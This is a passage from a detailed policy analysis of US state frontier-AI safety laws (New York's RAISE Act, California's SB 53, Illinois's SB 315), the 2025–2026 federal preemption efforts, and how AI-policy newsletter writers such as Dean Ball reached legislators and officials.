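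Both sides had spent money on the decision. Transformer found lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for the American Innovators Network, plus over $100,000 in digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. A political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an ad against Bores, who was running for Congress. Bores held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on her decisions. The American Prospect concluded that she had sided with the technology companies. That conclusion fits her first draft better than the final deal.

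The forecasts that Mowshowitz published in June were right that the bill would be signed but wrong about its content. He quoted o3-pro's estimate of a 65% chance that the bill would become law in its current form and a 15% chance that it would become law with chapter amendments. Traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of it becoming law in any form at 57%. The LessWrong post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* reported that the Manifold figure had risen to 80% by December 8, and warned that the market would count even a badly weakened bill as a success.

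### The law that takes effect in 2027

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish and follow a safety framework, and the attorney general can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Smaller frontier developers must also follow the 72-hour reporting rule, but the fines for missing it apply only to the larger developers.

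Large developers must also register every two years and share the cost of the new office within the Department of Financial Services. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by mid-November and that Attorney General Letitia James had set up a team to enforce the law.

The office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, a power that SB 53 gives no California agency. Ball had warned in 2024 that a standing AI regulator would look for more to do. When Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee in September 2026, she said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). This is some support for Ball's warning, although the suggestion came from the governor and concerned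 dangerous AI, not the schools and professions he had in mind. A shutdown requirement goes well beyond reporting, so it would probably need a new law.

### Illinois brings back the audits

Illinois enacted the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect on the same day as New York's law. It uses the same basic definitions and thresholds as the other two states' laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it also strengthens internal whistleblower channels and stops cities and counties from regulating AI.

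From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with weak standards could therefore pass. Under the earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, auditors would also have checked compliance with the duty to adopt appropriate safeguards and with the release bar.

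Newsletters covered SB 315. MultiState's weekly update, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, described the bill before Pritzker signed it and reported that OpenAI had endorsed the three states' shared approach as a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism." But neither Ball nor Mowshowitz seems to have given the bill the clause-by-clause treatment that SB 1047 received, and much of the detailed analysis came from law firms.

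It is harder to show that newsletters shaped Illinois's SB 315. The day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Ball suggested a separate bill on audits, but SB 1047 had already required audits, and drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act later did too. Illinois legislators could have taken the idea from any of those texts, and the published accounts of SB 315 don't credit a newsletter writer.

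## The federal push to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington tried to stop states from enforcing them. They put an override in a budget bill in the spring of 2025, tried to add one to a defense bill that autumn, and turned to an executive order in December after both attempts failed. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general override.

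### How preemption works

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above state law, so a valid act of Congress can displace a state's rules. Congress can do this expressly, by naming the laws that states may not enforce. A federal law can also displace state rules by implication, if it regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules, or if a state rule conflicts with it. If Congress gave AI developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gave them 72 hours, a company could obey both by reporting within 72 hours. New York's rule would probably survive unless Congress had expressly overridden it or a court decided that it defeated the purpose of the federal law.

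A president can't override state AI laws alone, because an executive order directs federal agencies but isn't an act of Congress. Agencies can issue regulations that override state law, but only under powers Congress has already given them, and Congress had given no agency general power over AI.

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can regulate people and companies but can't order a state legislature not to pass a law. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, distinguishes a moratorium, which stops states from passing new laws, from preemption, which makes state laws unenforceable. By that distinction, the 2025 "moratorium" was preemption, because it would have barred states from enforcing laws, including existing ones. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* also called it express preemption. The newsletter AI Frontiers called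 it "a prohibition, not preemption," because Congress would have put nothing in place of the state laws.

R Street used the legal term correctly, but history mostly supports AI Frontiers' complaint. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Congress has rarely displaced state law without a federal replacement. One exception is the 1998 ban on new state taxes on internet access, which began as a three-year pause and later became permanent.

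### The commerce-clause argument

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the Constitution limits state AI laws even if Congress does nothing. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have long read this as an implied limit on state laws that burden such commerce, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

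The main obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined animals, although most of the farms were in other states. Farmers could raise all their pigs to California's standard, keep a separate herd for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, that AI developers often have no such choice. For example, a lab in Texas that publishes a model's weights can't stop a company in New York from deploying the model.

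This argument is convincing for open-weight models but less so for a company that runs a model on its own servers, because the company can refuse customers in a particular state.

Their account of the state bills is less reliable. They wrote that under current proposals "every open source AI model developer would be compelled to comply," but the version of the RAISE Act then awaiting Hochul's decision covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on frontier models. They also wrote that Colorado's law had no provision limiting it to conduct or sales in the state, but the law defined developers and deployers as people "doing business in this state."

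A bigger problem is that their weighing of burdens and benefits is inconsistent. They said the RAISE Act only added paperwork and did nothing to strengthen protection against harmful AI, but later warned that it could stop a developer from releasing a model. A court would have to count that bar on release as a benefit as well as a burden. Hochul's rewrite removed the bar, which was the firm's best example of a burden. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act fails the *Pike* test.

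### The moratorium, May to July 2025

The House Energy and Commerce Committee put the moratorium into President Trump's budget bill in mid-May 2025 and approved it 30–24, along party lines, The Markup (2025) reported. The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, said the moratorium was necessary to resolve a patchwork of state rules. Under the text in *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, no state or local government could enforce, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The definition of automated decision systems could include fairly ordinary software that scores or ranks people.

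States could still enforce laws that removed obstacles to AI or simplified permits. They could also enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, that treated AI like other technology that did a comparable job. Before the House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22, Republicans added an exception for laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP.

The moratorium was in a budget bill because a budget "reconciliation" bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But the Senate's Byrd rule lets members object to provisions in a reconciliation bill that have little to do with federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state AI laws had little to do with either.

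The Senate Commerce Committee tried to fix this by tying the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42 billion fund for internet connections. Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, described the June 5 text as a ten-year moratorium that states would have to accept to receive broadband money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* added that Senator Ed Markey had found the original, unconditional ban also still in the bill. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Transformer that the new money was a "fig leaf" and that the Senate's parliamentarian would probably rule against the provision. He was wrong about the ruling; MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* reported later in June that the provision had cleared a key procedural hurdle.

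Some Republicans opposed the proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet" at the expense of states' rights. Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn also objected, as did 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans. Anthropic's Dario Amodei criticized the ban in The New York Times, and Wiener called it "truly gross," according to Fortune (2025).

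Supporters renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and cut it to five years. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a tentative compromise that would have let states keep general laws affecting AI if those laws imposed no "undue or disproportionate burden." Blackburn negotiated the deal and then abandoned it. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell to remove the whole provision.

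The vote count overstates how united the opposition was, because even the ban's leading sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the ban, blamed its failure on drafting flaws and procedural problems, including vague wording that reached further than Cruz's team had publicly claimed.

### What the ban would have done to two laws

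When the Senate voted, SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, so the text Newsom signed that September is a fairer test of what the moratorium would have blocked. The House version would have let California keep CalCompute, which restricts nobody, but not enforce the duty to publish a safety framework. That duty is a documentation requirement for AI developers, and developers of comparable software don't have one. The exception for criminal penalties wouldn't have applied, because SB 53's fines are civil.

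The whistleblower rules are harder to classify. They regulate how employers treat their staff rather than how models work, but they apply only to AI developers, so a company challenging them would have had a plausible argument that they were preempted.

The ban on enforcement would have lasted until the summer of 2035. Under the version tied to broadband funding, California could in principle have kept enforcing SB 53 by giving up the money.

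Deepfake laws show how odd the exceptions were. By May 2025, half the states had laws on AI deepfakes in political campaigns, according to a Public Citizen tracker cited by Fortune. A state that fined a campaign $5,000 for broadcasting an unlabeled AI-generated recording of an opponent could argue that it was regulating the campaign, not the AI system. R Street expected courts to read ambiguous wording narrowly, since they generally presume that Congress didn't mean to displace state law. But it thought courts would still apply the ban to laws with AI as their direct subject. A law that covers only AI-generated recordings seems to fit that description.

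The state could have kept its law by banning all deceptive fake recordings, however they were made, because the exception for general laws would then have applied. After the House's late change, it could also have made the broadcast a crime, so the bill the House passed might have let a state jail someone for a campaign deepfake but not impose a civil fine.

### A thousand bills

Supporters of an override usually argued that companies faced a patchwork of state rules, and they usually cited the number of bills as evidence. R Street counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, nearly all of them in the states. Perault and Ramaswamy also used the 1,000 figure, as did Thierer in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. The Markup reported nearly 600 draft bills in 45 states as of mid-May, citing a group that supports AI legislation. These counts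 differ by hundreds for almost the same period, presumably because people define an AI bill differently.

Most of these bills did not pass. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported that 38 states had passed about 100 measures. Reason dated all of them to July 2025, but the conference's count covered that year's sessions up to the summer. Out of 1,000 bills, 100 measures is about one in ten.

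Even that figure overstates the burden on AI companies. In June 2024, *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024) had already pointed out that many of that year's state bills were minor. Some set up committees to oversee how state agencies use AI. Such a law adds to the count but imposes no requirements on developers.

By the end of 2025, SB 53 and the RAISE Act were the main state laws that set safety duties for frontier developers, but neither had been enacted when Congress debated the moratorium. Colorado's act placed duties on developers of decision-making systems, though it hadn't taken effect. Texas had banned building AI systems for certain purposes, and a 2024 California law required developers to publish summaries of their training data. A full list of such laws would be longer, but much closer to a few dozen than to a thousand.

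A bill can cost a company money even if it doesn't pass, because someone has to read it and decide whether to fight it. Ball made a similar point in October 2025, writing that state laws would distract developers by "their sheer number and variety" even if they didn't amount to a patchwork. This worry is reasonable for a company with one lawyer, but the frontier bills rarely target companies that small.

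The frontier laws do not conflict, although the word "patchwork" also suggests conflicting rules. AI Frontiers argued more broadly that state laws so far added to one another without preventing a company from operating across state lines. A developer can write one safety framework with the detail New York requires, use it in California, and report every incident within New York's deadline. The laws would conflict only if one state required something another prohibited.

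Thierer made a different and better argument in his testimony, that one or two big states were setting the rules for the whole country: "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." People in Ohio can't vote for California legislators, yet a developer will usually apply California's rules to the model it sells in Ohio. But this is nearly the opposite of a patchwork, because if every company follows the strictest state, they all have one standard, and Thierer's objection is to who wrote it.

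### New alliances among the newsletters

Writers who had argued over SB 1047 didn't divide the same way over preemption. Thierer wanted an override as soon as possible, which fit his opposition to nearly all the state bills. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argued that states should stay free to regulate and that both parties had good reasons to want state laws, since everyone has an interest in protecting consumers from large technology companies. A group between them, including both Ball and Mowshowitz, would accept an override in exchange for a federal standard.

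Ball had supported preemption from early on. Besides writing his 2024 article with Rozenshtein, he drafted a bill that year with Chau and a third writer to stop states from passing laws like SB 1047. From the New World announced the bill in the hope of making such laws "illegal." Mowshowitz had defended SB 1047, but after the veto his *AI #91* reported "a lot of agreement" with Ball about federal options. Both thought the federal government was better placed than the states to regulate frontier models, but they disagreed about what to do while it did nothing.

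### Ball's federal standard

Ball published his own plan, *"Be It Enacted"*, in Hyperdimensional on October 2, 2025, three days after Newsom signed SB 53. He admitted that his doubts about the politics of preemption had grown. He proposed a trade in which the largest developers would have to disclose more and states would hold off on certain laws for three years.

The draft statute, Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, has two disclosure rules with different thresholds:

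- A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the past 36 months publishes a safety and security framework. It describes how the company tests for catastrophic risks and when it would stop training or deployment.
- A developer whose language model has at least 25 million monthly users in the United States, and that minors might use, publishes a "model specification," a document setting out how the model should behave. Developers of models made for children have to do so at any size.

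The spending test closes the gap in SB 53's revenue test. Ball thought Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily but has no products, should publish a framework without having to write a specification. He thought the companion chatbot company Character.AI should write a specification without having to publish a framework.

In exchange, Ball's draft would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. The ban would have applied only to rules about developing, training, evaluating or releasing models, so states could still have regulated people who use AI. Colorado could have required the Denver employer to tell applicants about its chatbot, but could not have told the chatbot's developer how to test it for bias. A state could have fined the campaign that broadcast a deepfake, but probably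 could not have made developers label everything their models generate.

The effect on SB 53 is less clear. The essay would bar states from *enacting* laws in the four areas, which would leave existing laws in place. The draft would bar them from "adopt[ing] or enforc[ing]" laws that impose "new substantive obligations," but it doesn't specify how new an obligation has to be. If that ban covered SB 53, Californians would have lost some protections. Ball's draft defines critical safety incidents more broadly than SB 53, counting stolen weights even if nobody is hurt, but it leaves companies to describe their own reporting commitments and sets no deadline for telling the government. Its disclosure rules also have no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower protections.

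About a week later, the newsletter writer Anton Leicht backed the idea of a trade but thought Ball's version offered safety advocates too little. *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* argued that they already had SB 53 and saw little danger of losing it, so a federal copy wouldn't persuade them. He thought they would need at least light-touch testing of models before release, or some company-level regulation of the largest AI companies. In return, Congress could preempt state laws on other subjects too.

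Leicht based his case on a forecast that jobs and child safety would dominate AI politics, leaving little influence for people worried about either catastrophe or overregulation. Unions and child-safety groups had helped defeat the moratorium, but he saw no reason for them to use their influence on rules about bioweapons. He also warned that a new political committee with $100 million, which soon ran an ad against Bores, would target safety advocates.

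Leicht's forecast did badly on frontier safety. Leicht saw no obvious way for it to become a bigger political issue and doubted that "warning shots" would be enough. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate afterwards, most noticeably among Trump administration officials. But Leicht was right about child safety, which became the White House's main offer to Congress in exchange for preemption.

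### From the Action Plan to the December order

Three weeks after the 99–1 vote, the White House published its AI Action Plan. Its passage on state laws was milder than the moratorium. The plan told agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's "regulatory climate" and to limit grants if the state's rules might make the money less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to look into whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's work. The plan said the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent" laws but didn't say which laws those were.

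In November, Trump called for a single federal standard in a Truth Social post, and supporters in Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. A draft executive order leaked on November 20. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) says the White House apparently paused the order while Congress tried and failed for a second time to pass preemption. The defense bill went ahead without it, and Trump signed a revised order on December 11.

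Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the order gave three reasons for acting against state laws. These were the patchwork, state rules that supposedly forced ideological bias into models, and laws that regulated conduct beyond a state's borders, which is the commerce-clause argument again. The order gave several agencies work to do:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court.
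- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and to announce that states with such laws could not receive some of their remaining broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.
- The FCC and the Federal Trade Commission had to consider federal standards or policies that might override state rules.
- White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress.

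The order did not block any state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order was signed. Some early accounts overstated the order's force. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, described it as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of state AI rules, and Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* made a similar claim in its title. Akin's *President Trump Unveils AI EO Advancing Federal Preemption of State Laws* correctly told clients that a national framework would ultimately need action by Congress.

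The order's exceptions also didn't stop the task force from challenging a state law meant to protect children. Morrison Foerster (2025) described them as limits on the legislation that the order called for. Fenwick, however, reassured readers that state laws on children and on government use of AI would not be invalidated.

The funding conditions have a similar weakness. Congress can attach conditions to money it gives the states, as the Senate tried to do in June, but a president can use only the discretion that Congress left when it created a program. The law that created the broadband program in 2021 did not mention AI laws. A state that lost money because of SB 53 would have had a decent case in court.

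### Courts and agencies in 2026

When the draft order leaked, the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, predicted that the litigation task force would have "slim pickings." It reasoned that companies with a strong case against a state law could sue without the Justice Department's help, but that none had yet sued over the most notable laws.

This forecast has held up well. The department's best-known interventions were in cases that Elon Musk's xAI had started. It joined the Colorado suit in the spring of 2026. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude pictures of real people. Such a statement gives the judge the government's opinion without making the government a party to the case. The department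 doesn't seem to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, the laws that frontier developers had to follow.

The agencies also had trouble finding current state laws to target. In July 2026 the administration published a proposal against state laws that it accused of imposing ideology on AI. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

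In November the Justice Department announced a second AI task force. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) explains that it coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI. It targets people who misuse the technology, whereas the litigation task force was set up to challenge states.

### What Congress was offered in 2026

The moratorium's failure changed what supporters of preemption asked for. In June 2025 Transformer asked whether lawmakers would regret proposing the moratorium, given the coalition it had created. By March 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), which favored preemption, described a consensus that Congress should not override state laws without a national framework.

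The White House released a four-page outline of such a framework that month, asking Congress to set child-safety rules, including ways for AI services to check users' ages, and to preempt state laws that imposed "undue burdens." States would keep their general laws and could decide how their own agencies used AI, but they could not regulate AI development. Just Security pointed out that "undue burden" has no established meaning in preemption law, so courts would have had to decide which state laws survived.

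Mowshowitz welcomed parts of the outline, especially its protections against government censorship, but objected to its central bargain. The White House wanted to end state rules on AI development, which meant SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and offered no federal rules on frontier models in their place, not even a disclosure requirement. He wrote that he might accept a well-drafted bill if it exempted state laws about frontier risks. Ball supported the outline, although it lacked the disclosure duties he had proposed in exchange for preemption five months earlier.

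On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that offered much more. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft looks a lot like the deal Leicht had recommended. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that found the draft too weak on "dangers of advanced AI."

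In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim expected dysfunction in Washington to stop the bill, and he has been right so far. Within days, IAPP reported, the White House was negotiating separately with Senator Blackburn, who had defeated the last moratorium, to combine preemption with child-safety rules.

By September, Congress had dozens of AI bills before it (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senate negotiators were working on one that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Wiener's 2024 bill had also contained a duty of care and a ban on releasing dangerous models, and many of its opponents had said that the federal government should set such rules.

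| Proposal | What states would have lost | What Congress would have added |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Enforcement of most AI-specific laws, for ten years | No rules for AI developers |
| Ball's draft, October 2025 | New duties for developers in four areas, for three years | Published safety frameworks and model specifications |
| White House outline, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, and others that impose "undue burdens" | Child-safety rules, nothing specific on frontier models |
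| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws "targeting the development of AI models," for three years | Duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models |

On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also asked Congress to set up a comprehensive federal AI framework immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

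Three weeks later, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts and accused it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the states relied on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, which apply to every kind of business. The House moratorium, Ball's draft and the White House outline would all have left such laws in place. Preemption on those terms would therefore have ended state rules written for AI but left AI companies answerable to 50 states under older, general laws.

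Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Any override bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

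## How newsletter analysis reached legislators, staff and governors

Newsletters have no formal role in lawmaking. When a trade group opposes a California bill, committee staff list the group in their analysis and often quote its letter. A newsletter writer usually needs someone else to pass an argument on. Public records show several ways this happened in 2024 and 2025, but they rarely show whether the argument changed anyone's mind.

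### A footnote in a letter to Virginia's governor

On February 20, 2025, Thierer and a colleague, Robert Melvin, wrote to Youngkin asking him to veto HB 2094 (R Street Institute, 2025, *Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094*). They wrote that the bill "essentially builds on the failed regulatory model" of the European Union, citing Ball's essay *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, published a week earlier. They copied the letter to two of Youngkin's deputy chiefs of staff and his director of legislative affairs, so people who advised him on bills received the essay's title and web address.

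This is the best-documented case of a newsletter reaching a governor's office, but it doesn't show that the essay had any effect there. The letter cites Ball only for the European comparison, which Youngkin left out of his veto message. He relied instead on existing law and the burden on small firms. Thierer and Melvin had made both points without citing Ball, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had made them a day earlier.

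R Street's Thierer had testified against the bill on January 27, more than two weeks before Ball published the essay. The essay gave Thierer a new source but did not prompt R Street's opposition.

### How the wastewater example spread

Ball's phishing example went through several versions. In the original, a hacker gets GPT-4 to write an email to the staff of a wastewater plant. In Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, Ball shortened it, asking only whether writing such an email with GPT-4 would count as a dangerous use and answering "quite possibly so." His longer version for The Orange County Register added a comparison to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

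Chamber of Progress reprinted that passage on its campaign page against SB 1047. Context Fund, another opponent of the bill, listed the op-ed as related reading in its *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*.

Like the original example, the email and the reprinted passage omit the bill's condition that the disaster be much harder to cause without a covered model, which is the example's main flaw. People who followed the newsletters could find Mowshowitz's reply to the original essay within days, but the trade group's page included neither the reply nor the condition.

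Legislative staff quoted Chamber of Progress's letters in two analyses of the bill. California Senate Judiciary Committee staff quoted a complaint about "speculative fiction," and staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted one about special treatment for derivative models. Neither passage concerned Ball's example. The example reached a group whose letters the staff read, but the quoted passages don't show that it reached the staff.

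Cowen's links, Lee's cross-post of the essay on the EU and Chau's recommendation in From the New World brought Ball's work to readers of other newsletters. In Hyperdimensional's *Take Off*, Ball put his own audience at only a little over 7,500 people in April 2025, after 75 essays.

Fei-Fei Li's Fortune article got further with politicians than any of these newsletter posts. According to a passage Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten, members of Congress cited it prominently in their letter against the bill, and so did Pelosi in her statement. Pelosi called Li one of the top AI thinkers globally. A politician looking for an authority to cite would easily have chosen Li over Ball, who had told his readers he wasn't a lawyer.

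### A debate with one of the bill's sponsors

In the spring of 2024, Ball also argued directly with Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and whose organization was one of its sponsors. Nathan Labenz hosted them on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, along with Steve Newman, an entrepreneur who had created the software that became Google Docs. Labenz said at the start that he had read the bill closely, along with Mowshowitz's analysis of it.

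Wiener's office had already told Labenz that there would be many chances to amend the bill over the next several months. Labenz was due to interview Wiener the following week and promised to bring him the best ideas he received. Calvin explained that the sponsors gave technical advice and suggested wording, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions.

Ball argued that the United States shouldn't have a single regulator for AI, just as it has no department of electricity or computers. He wanted each agency to deal with AI in its own field. Calvin said that he also disliked unnecessary bureaucracy, but that commercial pressure was pushing companies to release models quickly. He didn't want to wait another year, because a new law takes a long time to put into practice.

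By the end of August, the legislature had removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, the regulator Ball objected to, from SB 1047. The debate may not have been the reason. Anthropic had asked for the same change in writing in July, and Mowshowitz wrote that the company was behind many of the last amendments. Calvin credited conversations with industry, academics and the open-source community, but it is unclear whether he meant to include Ball, a research fellow at a university-affiliated center.

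Labenz gave Ball more credit in 2025. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he said that Ball's early criticism had drawn supporters of open source and technological progress into the debate and led to several rounds of changes to the bill. Labenz had followed the debate closely, so his opinion is some evidence of Ball's influence, but he was introducing a guest he admired and didn't name any specific revisions.

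### How a state senator heard about AI risk

Some of the influence on SB 1047 came through unrecorded conversations. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that someone asked his ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She hadn't known that states had senators, and she worked out what to say on the drive to his office. A few months later, she heard that he had taken it to heart and was thinking about how to help.

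Alexander calls this part of the story behind SB 1047. He also quotes a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea after attending "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, and concludes, "I guess it wasn't entirely due to my ex." His evidence is a secondhand memory, and he gives no date.

Calvin gave a less colorful account on the podcast. He said Wiener announced in mid-2023 that he intended to legislate on AI, then asked the sponsors to help him work out the details. Calvin's organization existed partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for more direct help than its parent charity could give. The two accounts are compatible, since a conversation could have interested Wiener in the subject before lawyers helped draft the bill.

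The newsletter played no part in the events Alexander describes, and he reported the meeting only after the veto. The story shows that a newsletter writer may know the people who brief a legislator, and that readers normally can't find this out. Opponents had connections too. Alexander names Ron Conway, an investor and Newsom ally who "apparently lobbied against the bill," though Alexander's sources for most of the post were anonymous supporters of SB 1047.

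### Ball's jobs after 2024

Ball's writing also helped him get a job in government, though he told Labenz that he never actively sought one. Within about two weeks of the November 2024 election, he published an essay on what he thought the new administration should do about AI. People he knew who were joining the administration contacted him, and he eventually spoke with Michael Kratsios, who was to head the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Kratsios offered him a job fairly quickly, but it took several months to work out how a small office with a fixed budget could hire him.

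Ball left Mercatus for OSTP in April 2025 and stopped publishing Hyperdimensional every week. He became the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July. OSTP has no formal power over other agencies, but Ball explained in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that when agencies send in conflicting comments, "the person who adjudicates is the person who holds the pen." Ball held the pen for most of the process, and until the last minute he showed each agency only the parts of the plan that concerned it.

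Ball also said he had done most of his research for the plan before he joined the White House, where staff have little time to develop new ideas. He had spent the previous 16 months writing Hyperdimensional, so this is the closest link between a newsletter and a government document in this period. The link depends on his own account, however, and he had also worked at think tanks for a decade. The plan only recommends actions to agencies.

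Readers also can't assume that any particular sentence in the plan reflects Ball's own view. He told Labenz that a White House staffer's job is to carry out the president's objectives. The plan's advice to consider a state's "regulatory climate" when awarding AI funding fits his support for preemption, but it also resembles a condition that congressional Republicans had just tried to attach to broadband money.

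Ball left in August 2025 after four months. He joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and planned to continue the newsletter, according to ExecutiveGov's *Dean Ball Appointed Senior Fellow at Foundation for American Innovation*. In June 2026, he announced in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that he would lead a new OpenAI team called Strategic Futures. He started on July 6 and kept a connection with the think tank, according to its *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026).

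The team Dean Ball joined at OpenAI works on legislative proposals and on how the company governs itself. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball distinguished the team from the company's lobbying group, which Chris Lehane runs. He said he could no longer think clearly about AI companies as centers of power without working inside one. He also kept the freedom to write in public.

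Officials read Ball's work, or at least knew of it, and wanted him on their staff, which is probably a bigger effect than any footnote. But a new administration looks for people who already agree with it. Ball said he would have published much the same essay if Kamala Harris had won, with less hope of seeing the ideas carried out. The White House didn't need his essays to become skeptical of AI regulation. According to MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Dean Ball as Senior AI, Emerging Tech Advisor*, the OSTP team he joined already included Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047.

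Readers of Ball's work have reason to check when he wrote it. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of him, notes that OpenAI paid a lobbying firm $107,750 in 2024 to work on AI legislation, including SB 1047, and that Ball, like OpenAI, opposed the bill. That is accurate, but he joined the company two years later, and no published evidence suggests that OpenAI influenced his 2024 essays. The federal disclosure rules he proposed in October 2025 would have applied to OpenAI too.

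Since July 2026, Ball has had a financial interest when he writes about SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws, or preemption, because OpenAI has duties under SB 53 and will have them under the other two laws. Ball (2026) launched his team's blog with *Introducing Intelligence Age*, which includes a notice that posts give their authors' views and not the company's. The notice is useful, but it doesn't remove his financial interest. Calvin's explanations of SB 1047 warrant the same care, because his employer sponsored the bill.

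### What legislative staff cited

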